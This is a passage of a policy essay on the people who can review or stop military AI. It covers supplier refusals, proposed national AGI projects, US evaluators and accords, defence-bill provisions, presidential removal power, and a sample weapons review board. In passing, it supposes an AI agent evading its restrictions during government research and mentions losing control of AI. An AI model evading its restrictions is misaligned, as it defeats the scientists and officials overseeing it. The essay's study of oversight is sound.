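| Number of suppliers | Chance that all refuse, if each has a 50% chance of refusing | Chance that all refuse, if each has a 90% chance |
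| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 43% |

With eight suppliers, even a widely shared objection often won't stop a project. President Truman similarly did not need the scientists who had advised against the hydrogen bomb, because other physicists were willing to build it.

In practice, suppliers do not decide independently of one another. Press coverage and staff organising across companies can both lead several suppliers to refuse at the same time. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology. Punishing one company can also push others towards accepting. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and companies that watched the dispute may accept the Pentagon's terms without arguing publicly.

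Anthropic had leverage partly because its products were hard for the government to replace. The military used its models in the war with Iran even after the talks had failed, according to Freedom Bunker. In April, while the company was still designated, White House officials discussed working with it on Mythos, a new model that can find security flaws in software. Press reports at the time said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model. But this dependence also limited what the refusal achieved, because the government kept using Anthropic's technology while it fought the company in court.

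Court protection and money helped Anthropic hold out. It estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect, and the March injunction prevented much of that loss. In November the company raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A start-up that sells only to the Pentagon could not afford the same fight, even with a strong legal case.

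### Why suppliers cannot replace reviewers

Even a supplier that wins such a dispute protects people only against the uses it chose to forbid. Anthropic's two limits would not have stopped an officer from using Claude to recommend targets and then spending 20 seconds checking each one, because a human would still have made the decision. The limits also applied only to Anthropic's models, and the tank-hunting drone might use recognition software written by its own manufacturer, which wants to sell the drone.

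Suppliers also lack most of what a reviewer needs. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not test a finished weapon against decoys or read the classified plans for using that weapon. A company can also abandon its restrictions when its leaders or its market change, as Google did in 2025, without a legislature's approval and without explaining the decision to anyone but its shareholders.

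Government reviewers could still use what suppliers know. Before approving a weapon, the Pentagon could require the company that trained its software to list in writing the conditions in which the software is unreliable, and require the approving officials to answer each point. This would fit an "any lawful use" contract, because the Pentagon would remain free to go ahead. The officials would then know about the risk that the software mistakes tractors for tanks, and would have to sign a statement accepting that risk if they approved the weapon.

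## Review inside government projects to build advanced AI

A company can refuse a military use of its model because it owns the model. If the government built the most capable AI systems itself, or merged the companies that build them into its own project, an objection would have to come from somebody inside the project. No government is known to have such a project, but several prominent people have proposed or predicted one. Most of them have said much more about speed and secrecy than about who could stop it.

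### The proposals

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI companies and top priority for the project's supplies, but its recommendation did not include a safety reviewer. The project could also have borrowed few rules from the private sector. According to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI companies much.

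Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power. He wants the government to manage the safety problems and provide a "sane chain of command" because he doesn't trust company executives with a technology he compares to the nuclear button. A chain of command establishes who gives orders, but a safety engineer who thinks an order is wrong also needs someone outside that chain to appeal to.

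In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. They think China would notice the enormous data centres and try to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage or losing control of its AI. China could hack the project or, in the worst case, attack the data centres. They expect such threats to deter both countries from attempting such a project, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The paper is about relations between states and does not design a safety office for an American project. Under its scheme, the power to stop the project belongs to a hostile government, which would have as much reason to sabotage a safe project that was winning as a dangerous one.

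In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) tentatively conclude that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. The research group Forethought, which published it, calls it a rough research note. Hadshar and Davidson would rather improve both outcomes, merged or separate projects, than campaign for one, and they list governance structures among the things that need work. They leave safety review to further research and do not propose a reviewer.

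Two reports from 2025 come closer to a design. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has about 26 pages on security, followed by chapters on controlling AI and on the chain of command that total about 12 pages. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes direct government control and proposes seven safety features. Forethought has also studied a project shared between governments, in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but describes that research as work in progress that it does not plan to continue. A shared project might help reviewers in one respect, because an American president could not dismiss a partner government for objecting.

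### Whether one project would have more time for safety

The argument for a single project starts from competition between companies. If a company waits six more months because its safety staff want more testing, a rival that does not wait may take its customers. Aschenbrenner believes this pressure overrides safety at private companies. A merged project would have no domestic rival, so it could use part of its lead over China for testing. The numbers in the table are invented.

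| Situation | Lead over the nearest rival | Lead after six months of testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several American companies | 2 months, over another American company | Lost |
| One American project | 9 months, over China | 3 months |
| One American project, and China speeds up or steals a model | 4 months, over China | Lost |

The second row describes a real advantage that matters for safety review. It is unclear whether the outcome in the third row is more likely. A single project gives spies fewer places to attack, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, but it might also prompt China to work faster. Bureaucracy could also use up some of the lead before the testers got any of it.

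The argument also assumes that leaders would use the lead for testing, and the original Manhattan Project is poor evidence for that. The United States started it largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but Los Alamos kept working at full speed towards its first test in July. The war with Japan gave leaders another reason to hurry, so the comparison is imperfect, but Germany's defeat did not give anyone inside the project time to reconsider.

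### What a critic inside the project would lose

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late in 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He had to agree not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues. Today, an AI researcher who objects to a company's decisions can join a competitor and, within the limits of a contract, explain why. If the government absorbed every leading company, the researcher would have no comparable American employer to join. The objection might also be classified, and publishing it could then be a crime.

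Secrecy can also delay an objection until it is useless. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had been publicly given surrender terms and had refused them. They sent the petition through official channels. It reached the war secretary's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Truman probably never saw it.

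A single project might also lose independent evaluators. Suppose an evaluation team has a 40% chance of finding a dangerous fault in a model. If three teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The government could keep this advantage by employing all three teams, but only if they worked independently and none needed a common superior's permission to report a fault.

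The American nuclear programme has an arrangement of this kind. The government opened Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory alongside Los Alamos. A 2002 law requires the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to assess the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile every year, using teams of experts to challenge the findings. The secretaries of energy and defense must pass the reports to the president unchanged, and the president must send them to Congress. A state AI project could copy this fairly easily, but it would have to divide its computing power between laboratories, and their competition for money and prestige could bring back some of the racing that the merger was supposed to end.

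National rivalry is harder to design around. A company that delays a model loses sales, but the head of a national project who delays one may be accused of letting China win. The evidence of China's progress would probably be classified, and a safety engineer might not have the clearance to check it. Truman faced a similar fear about the Soviet Union when he approved the hydrogen bomb. This objection would be weaker if leaders knew they had a long lead.

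Private companies are not a very high standard for comparison, since they keep many safety results confidential and their executives can also overrule safety staff. But a single project would give leaders more freedom to wait while removing many of the people who could press them to do so. It would therefore help most under a leader who already wanted careful review and so needed the least pressure from reviewers.

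### The bodies that exist

The government programmes and agreements in force in 2026 fall well short of a state AGI project, but they are the nearest thing to one and show what powers governments have so far been willing to give reviewers.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Power to stop training or release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genesis Mission (US) | Energy secretary, who may name a political appointee | Over the department's own work, but no independent reviewer has it |
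| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Commerce Department | None |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Science department | None |
| National Security Agency, under the June 2026 order | President, with the Senate's consent | None |
| White House Accord | Each company's board | Only what the company already had |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | President | None announced |

### The Genesis Mission

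President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department to build a computing platform, train AI models for science, and let AI agents test hypotheses, sometimes using robotic laboratories. The order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, does not set AGI as a goal. By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

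The order's detailed security rules require the energy secretary to protect classified data, vet users and enforce cybersecurity standards. But the order does not require anyone to check whether a model is safe before training continues or before other scientists receive it. The secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users, scientific results and partnerships. The required subjects do not include accidents or unexpected behaviour by AI agents.

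The laboratories' existing safety rules still apply, and one is stronger than anything in the order. The Energy Department's worker safety regulation lets laboratory workers stop work when they find staff exposed to an imminent danger, such as a gas leak. The order gives no similar right to a scientist who notices an AI agent evading its restrictions. The department could extend the regulation to training runs without waiting for Congress.

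Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil's two roles make criticism awkward, because a government scientist who doubts the mission may depend on his office for other research money. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes accounts of his office diverting research funds to Genesis.

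Bennet (2026) reports in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that the department is also developing a model called Genesis-Science-1 with the company Arcee. The department plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that any scientist can run and adapt it. This is useful for checking research, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Stop authority would therefore be worthless after release, and any safety review has to come before it. Organisations that offer their own models to the programme must document their training data and evaluation methods, which would give a reviewer a starting point.

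### Government evaluators

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test the most capable models. In 2025 the two governments renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from both names. They test companies' models under voluntary agreements, and neither is a regulator. In late 2024 they jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

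If either institute finds a dangerous ability in a model, it can tell the company and its own government, and it may publish the result. The company decides what to do. Publication can make a reckless release embarrassing, but the company may then withhold its next model from the institute, which gives evaluators a reason to be tactful. Both institutes belong to government departments, and neither was created by its own statute, so ministers or a commerce secretary could narrow their work without a vote in the legislature.

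In June 2026 Trump gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) orders a classified process for measuring models' ability to attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners.

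If the NSA discovers on day 20 that a model can break into the controls of a power grid, it can share the assessment with the developer and warn the president, but the order does not let it delay the release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The NSA also has mixed interests, because it breaks into foreign networks and may want the ability that makes the model dangerous. Its expertise in recognising that ability is a good reason to involve it, though perhaps alongside an evaluator with no use for the model.

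Even this voluntary process met resistance. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR calls the June version scaled back, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, attributes the withdrawal to fears about American competitiveness. If a review that companies may decline can raise such fears, a compulsory one would face much stronger opposition.

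### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In the accord's main commitments, as quoted by The Western Journal, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that any problems are fixed.

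This would be a reasonable structure inside a company, because an auditor who reports to the board can bypass a chief executive who does not want to hear about a fault. But the accord does not require a company to pause training while it fixes the fault, and there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The commitments apply to companies, so they would not cover a model that the government trained itself.

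Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, who also supervises the Pentagon's board for waiving requirements. The group's task, according to Trump's announcement as quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, is to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Any objection it raised would therefore go to the people who created it, and the announcement doesn't require them to answer.

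Some members have legal powers through their own posts. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can investigate a company and take it to court, though usually after the harm has happened. The Justice Department has set up a task force as its contact with Clayton's group, and prosecutors should notify the task force before bringing charges in AI cases if it asks them to, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This notice may prevent contradictory prosecutions, but it also gives senior political appointees a chance to intervene before prosecutors charge a company.

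The Force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the government's role. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He may let AI companies create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton knows a strong version of this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. That body can expel a broker from the business because federal law makes membership compulsory for most firms that deal with the public. If AI companies' membership were voluntary, a company could leave when the organisation told it to stop a training run.

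## What Congress and the courts can protect

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force by announcement and could end it the same way. He can't repeal a statute without Congress, so a statute can protect military reviewers' authority more firmly than any order or directive can. The strength of that protection depends on what the statute requires and whether anyone can enforce it.

### What the authorisation acts require

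Congress sets much of its defence policy in an annual authorisation act. The acts for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 all deal with autonomous weapons, mainly by requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress what it has done.

Section 251 of the 2024 act requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and to explain the change. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver. The 2026 act adds a duty to notify Congress of waivers under the directive.

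The Institute for Law & AI also highlights two broader measures in the 2026 act. One is a framework for assessing and overseeing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The other, in section 1535, is a steering committee led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, which must study where AI is heading and how the Pentagon should govern it.

These provisions require only reports or studies, so the Pentagon doesn't need anyone's approval under them to change the directive, grant a waiver or field a weapon. The older law is stronger because it bars full-rate production of a major weapon until the director of operational testing has reported on it.

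The reporting duties still limit secrecy. If Hegseth updated Directive 3000.09 by his deadline of 3 September 2026, the defence committees should have known by 3 October, even if the public did not. But the 2024 duty covers only changes to that directive, so it did not apply to the Pentagon's January strategy or its April targeting doctrine, though both affected how the military uses AI. The Barrier Removal Board could also excuse a drone from a testing rule outside the directive without triggering the 2026 duty.

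### The fiscal 2027 bill

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes large parts of a bill that Senator Mark Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

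Kelly's amendment would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) says it would effectively override President Trump's June order to update the directive, by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from decisions to kill. That seems too strong, because the bill forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), and this is the directive's own flexible standard. Under it, an officer could still launch the tank-hunting drone and let it find tanks on its own.

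The more practical protection is a list of features that a reviewer could check. According to the Arms Control Association, a system must let operators supervise it, intervene and end its attack. It must also have a fail-safe that allows manual control and record how it selected its targets. An enemy could make supervision impossible by jamming a drone's radio, so the Army might have to show that the drone stops attacking when it loses contact. That would be a significant restriction, since many commanders want autonomy because radios fail in war.

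The bill would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would restore part of the Biden framework that Trump rescinded, and a later president could not repeal it without Congress. The bill leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The committee also wants to prohibit AI that monitors, tracks, profiles or targets people in the United States, though other Democrats had proposed more specific safeguards.

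The review could still have two weaknesses once it is written into law. If the final act copies the deputy secretary's power to waive the senior review, the waiver will have a statutory basis too. The bill also makes the office of operational testing responsible for ensuring that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon had already halved that office's staff, and its 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office would have trouble meeting this responsibility if its engineers couldn't visit the trials.

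The House bill would instead create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix problems with AI across the Pentagon, from development and testing to purchase and use, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate's version is a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Either one would help a reviewer argue for stopping a weapon, but would not itself stop it. If drones from three units had each nearly attacked a tractor, for example, the reviewer could cite records of all three incidents rather than a hypothetical risk.

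None of this was law by early December. On 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on its version of the defence bill, because Democrats objected to the cost and to the war with Iran. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and staff from the two chambers have been negotiating since September. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, took the first procedural step towards a vote on a large package that might include the defence bill. Thune said the text could come out that weekend, according to the same report.

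Without a final text, nobody outside the talks can tell which AI provisions have survived. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists total spending, Iran and share buybacks by defence companies among the main disputes, but not AI. That could mean the negotiators agree on the AI rules, or that few would fight to keep them. The incident records probably have the best chance of surviving, since both chambers proposed a version. If Congress passes nothing before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress has to start again.

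### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will chair the committees that oversee the Pentagon from January. They will have between 54 and 56 Senate seats, with two races undecided, according to The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*. Reed and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on the two armed services committees, are the obvious candidates to chair those committees, and Reed helped write the Senate's AI rules.

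A committee chair can call hearings, subpoena documents and decide what goes into the first draft of the next authorisation act. A Democratic chair could ask for a list of everything the Barrier Removal Board has waived, and force Hegseth to provide it or refuse. Democrats have promised such oversight, including of the Pentagon's contracts, according to Legal 500.

The Democrats can't easily make law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which in the Senate means 67 votes. With 56 seats, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans to override a veto. Congress did override Trump's veto of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, but legislators from both parties wanted that act for its money and its pay rise. A separate bill to protect weapons reviewers would have far fewer supporters, so the annual defence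 act is the best route for AI rules, and possibly the only one.

### Who can be dismissed

For most of the last century, Congress could protect some officials by statute from dismissal by the president. In 1926, the Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. But nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission. President Franklin Roosevelt had removed a commissioner without giving a cause that the statute recognised, and the Court ruled against him because it thought the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress relied on that exception to build dozens of independent agencies.

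The U.S. Supreme Court began to doubt the exception in the 1980s, refused to extend it in 2010 and 2020, and ended it on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the president may dismiss a trade commissioner at will because the commission makes binding rules, decides cases and sues in the government's name. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire", which is close to Feaver's argument for letting civilian leaders be wrong.

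Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the history was far less settled than Roberts claimed. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be different. The Court upheld job protection for the Fed's governors that same day, reasoning that central banks have a distinct history. An AI safety board has no such history.

If Congress created a board of five experts with fixed six-year terms and the power to refuse approval for autonomous weapons, the president could very probably dismiss all five. Their terms would then set only the latest date on which they must leave. Deciding whether the armed forces may use a weapon looks at least as executive as suing a company, and the president would also cite his role as commander in chief. The ruling does not explicitly settle the case, because the Court's examples of executive power all involve private parties and this board would deal with the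 Pentagon. The board itself should survive, because the Court has usually struck down only the protection from dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force.

Congress could instead place the experts in the legislative branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress, not the president, can remove him. But the Court ruled in 1986 that he may not carry out the laws for that reason.

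| Kind of reviewer | Can it refuse approval for a weapon? | Can the president dismiss its members? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board in the executive branch | Yes | Almost certainly, at will |
| Agency that assists Congress | No, it can only investigate and report | No |
| Lower-ranking official appointed by the secretary of defense | Yes, within limits | Undecided |

The last row matters most for weapons review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court has twice let Congress restrict the removal of such "inferior officers", and the *Slaughter* opinion did not explicitly address them. One of the two cases, from 1886, concerned a naval cadet engineer. It might still be lawful for the secretary to appoint a chief safety engineer who could be dismissed only for misconduct, but few lawyers would now promise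 that. The director of Naval Reactors never depended on this kind of protection, since the secretaries of energy and the Navy can agree to end his term early.

Apart from job protection, Congress can still set procedures for agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must act. It suggests that Congress could respond to the ruling by requiring quorums (a minimum number of members for a decision) or larger voting majorities.

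When a board loses its quorum and can't act, the effect on the administration depends on what the board does. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, including whistleblowers, had no quorum from 2017 to 2022, and more than 3,000 cases piled up. An administration accused of punishing its staff loses little from such a delay. But if a weapons board has to approve each drone, a president who dismisses most of its members can't get his own drones approved.

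### Why courts seldom judge a weapon

A court can decide a case only if the person bringing it has standing, which means they must show a real or imminent injury of their own. A citizen who thinks the Pentagon skipped a required test lacks standing because everyone else has the same complaint. Individual legislators usually fail for a similar reason. The people a drone might hurt are mostly abroad and can't know beforehand that it will hurt them. The Supreme Court has largely barred soldiers from suing over injuries connected with their service, and it applied that rule to James Stanley, who sued after the Army gave him LSD.

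Secrecy can end a lawsuit even after it starts. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians aboard asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without looking at the report. When the Air Force eventually declassified it, the report described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment. The government could easily withhold a test report on a drone in the same way.

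Judges also defer to officers on military questions. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted two restrictions that a lower court had imposed to protect whales from the Navy's sonar training, largely because senior officers had testified that the restrictions would hurt readiness. Such deference is often sensible, because a judge has no good way to decide whether a 2% error rate is acceptable for a weapon that may save a brigade, and elected leaders have a better claim to decide it.

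Courts are more useful when someone has lost a job, money or a contract and the question is whether officials followed a procedure. Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon's designation threatened its revenue. The dismissed inspectors general could sue over the missing notice to Congress, though the judge did not reinstate them. Even then, a court can check compliance with a statute that requires a board to approve a weapon in writing much more easily than with one that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it can do so only if someone with standing sues.

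### Money and confirmation

Congress can also forbid the Pentagon to spend money on a weapon until it meets some condition. An official who knowingly ignores the ban may be committing a crime, although prosecutions for this are practically unknown. The strength of the ban depends on who decides whether the Pentagon has met the condition. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 bill would forbid troop reductions in Korea until the secretary of defense certifies that they are in the national interest, so a secretary who wants the reductions can stop the ban himself. A ban on fielding a drone until the test director certifies it would be stronger, because the decision would belong to someone other than the official who wants to field it quickly.

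Congress can enforce the duty to report by withholding smaller sums, such as travel money, because officials who can't travel may be more likely to deliver overdue reports. The fiscal 2026 act held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited video of strikes on boats. The Senate's 2027 bill also contains many travel limits on officials who have not met set objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

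Before confirming a test director or general counsel, senators can ask the nominee to promise publicly to report every waiver, and from January a Democratic majority can reject anyone who won't. But the promise isn't enforceable, the president can dismiss the official after confirmation, and he can often leave an acting official in the post for seven months or more.

### Telling Congress

A test engineer who finds that a company left tractors out of the drone's trials can report it in different ways depending on who employs him. A soldier may write to any member of Congress or to an inspector general, and a 1988 law forbids commanders from punishing him for it. Civilian employees have had a right to take information to Congress since 1912, and a 1989 law protects them against reprisals. Another statute protects defence contractors' employees who report a danger to public safety or a serious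 abuse of a contract.

None of this protects someone who gives classified test results to a newspaper, and the rules for secret intelligence programmes are narrower still. An employee of the National Security Agency with an urgent concern generally starts with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress received it within weeks, but only after its existence had become public.

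Inspectors general are also less independent at the Pentagon than elsewhere. The defense secretary may stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence if he thinks national security requires it, and the inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. The engineer's other safeguards are also limited. They can get his warning to a legislator, but if his superiors demote him anyway, his appeal may go to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump keep one of the board's members out of office while she challenged her removal.

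### A design for one review board

The following design is the author's illustration, and its numbers are the author's choices rather than findings. It assumes that the president can dismiss the members, so it is meant to ensure that their absence has serious consequences.

Congress creates a board of five people with technical, legal and military experience. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them, and at least three must take part in any decision. The statute covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, and software that recommends targets for lethal force. The Army cannot field the tank-hunting drone until the board approves the tested version in writing, for stated terrain and weather.

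The president or the secretary of defense can waive this requirement, because an elected leader should be able to take the risk openly. Whoever issues the waiver must answer the board's objections in writing and send the waiver and the board's findings to the armed services committees within seven days. The waiver expires after 90 days and can be renewed once. After that, keeping the drone in service requires the board's approval or a new law. Congress can't give one committee the power to cancel the waiver, because the Supreme Court ruled out such legislative vetoes in 1983, but it can set the expiry date in advance.

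The board also has its own line in the budget. Suppose it handles 120 approvals a year, for the 40 new weapons and 80 substantial changes in the earlier example, and each takes an analyst 40 days. That is 4,800 days of work, which requires about 22 analysts working 220 days each. With 11 analysts, the board would have to skip half the cases or spend half as long on each, so the statute ties the number of analysts to the number of cases.

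| Feature | Pressure it resists | Pressure it does not resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statutory sign-off | New directives, deadlines that turn silence into consent, reorganisation | Dismissal of members and the choice of more compliant ones |
| Written waiver | Quiet exemptions and blame that nobody can trace | A leader who is happy to sign |
| Notice within seven days | Secrecy towards Congress | Harm in the first week, or legislators who don't object |
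| Expiry after 90 days | Emergency exceptions that become permanent | Irreversible use during the 90 days |
| Protected budget | Staff cuts presented as savings | Hiring freezes, slow security clearances and a refusal to spend the money |

The illustration in the first section shows why it matters that waivers expire. The leader, who put the risk at 0.5%, weighed a benefit of 10 against 5.5 (2.5 for his share of the expected harm and 3 for the burden of overriding the board) and went ahead. Suppose those figures cover a year, and 8 of the 10 units of benefit come in the first three months because of a sudden attack. With a waiver that never expires, he overrides the board once and the drone stays in service all year. With a 90-day waiver, he still signs the first one, because the benefit of 8 exceeds 3.6 (about 0.6 for his share of that quarter's expected harm and 3 for the burden of overriding).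 In each later quarter the benefit is only about 0.7, so he lets the waiver lapse and the drone goes back to the board.

The budget may be less safe than it looks. Congress had approved about $4 billion in foreign aid, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold it while a lawsuit over the money continued. If the law set a required number of analysts, Congress could at least see when there were fewer.

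The Pentagon could also call the drone a "loitering sensor with an optional strike function" and decide that the law doesn't apply, so the statute should let the board decide which systems it covers, subject to the same written waiver. The quorum requirement would also let the Senate block every new autonomous weapon by refusing to confirm anyone, including a defensive weapon that soldiers badly need. The waiver would cover the first 180 days of such a dispute, after which the two sides would have to settle it.

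All of this assumes that Congress wants careful review, and it may not. The bill that contains the Senate's AI rules also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and to spread AI agents "at scale and speed" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Along with its incident programme, the House bill includes a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Field reports that legislators worry the Pentagon has been too slow to use the flexible buying powers they gave it. Section 917 would let a new drone command run its own operational tests.

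Legislators also have local factories to protect. In 2012 the Army wanted to stop upgrading its Abrams tanks for a few years, but Congress funded the upgrades anyway. A member whose district builds a tank-hunting drone may not welcome a review board that keeps finding that the drone mistakes tractors for tanks. Roberts made a similar point in *Slaughter*, writing that agencies independent of the president often become more subservient to Congress.

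A later Congress can repeal any statute, and one line in a thousand-page authorisation act could exempt the drone from review. A statute could still require the board to send its findings on any weapon named in a bill to both armed services committees before the vote. Members who wanted the drone quickly could still vote for it, but they would have its error rate beforehand and their votes would be recorded.
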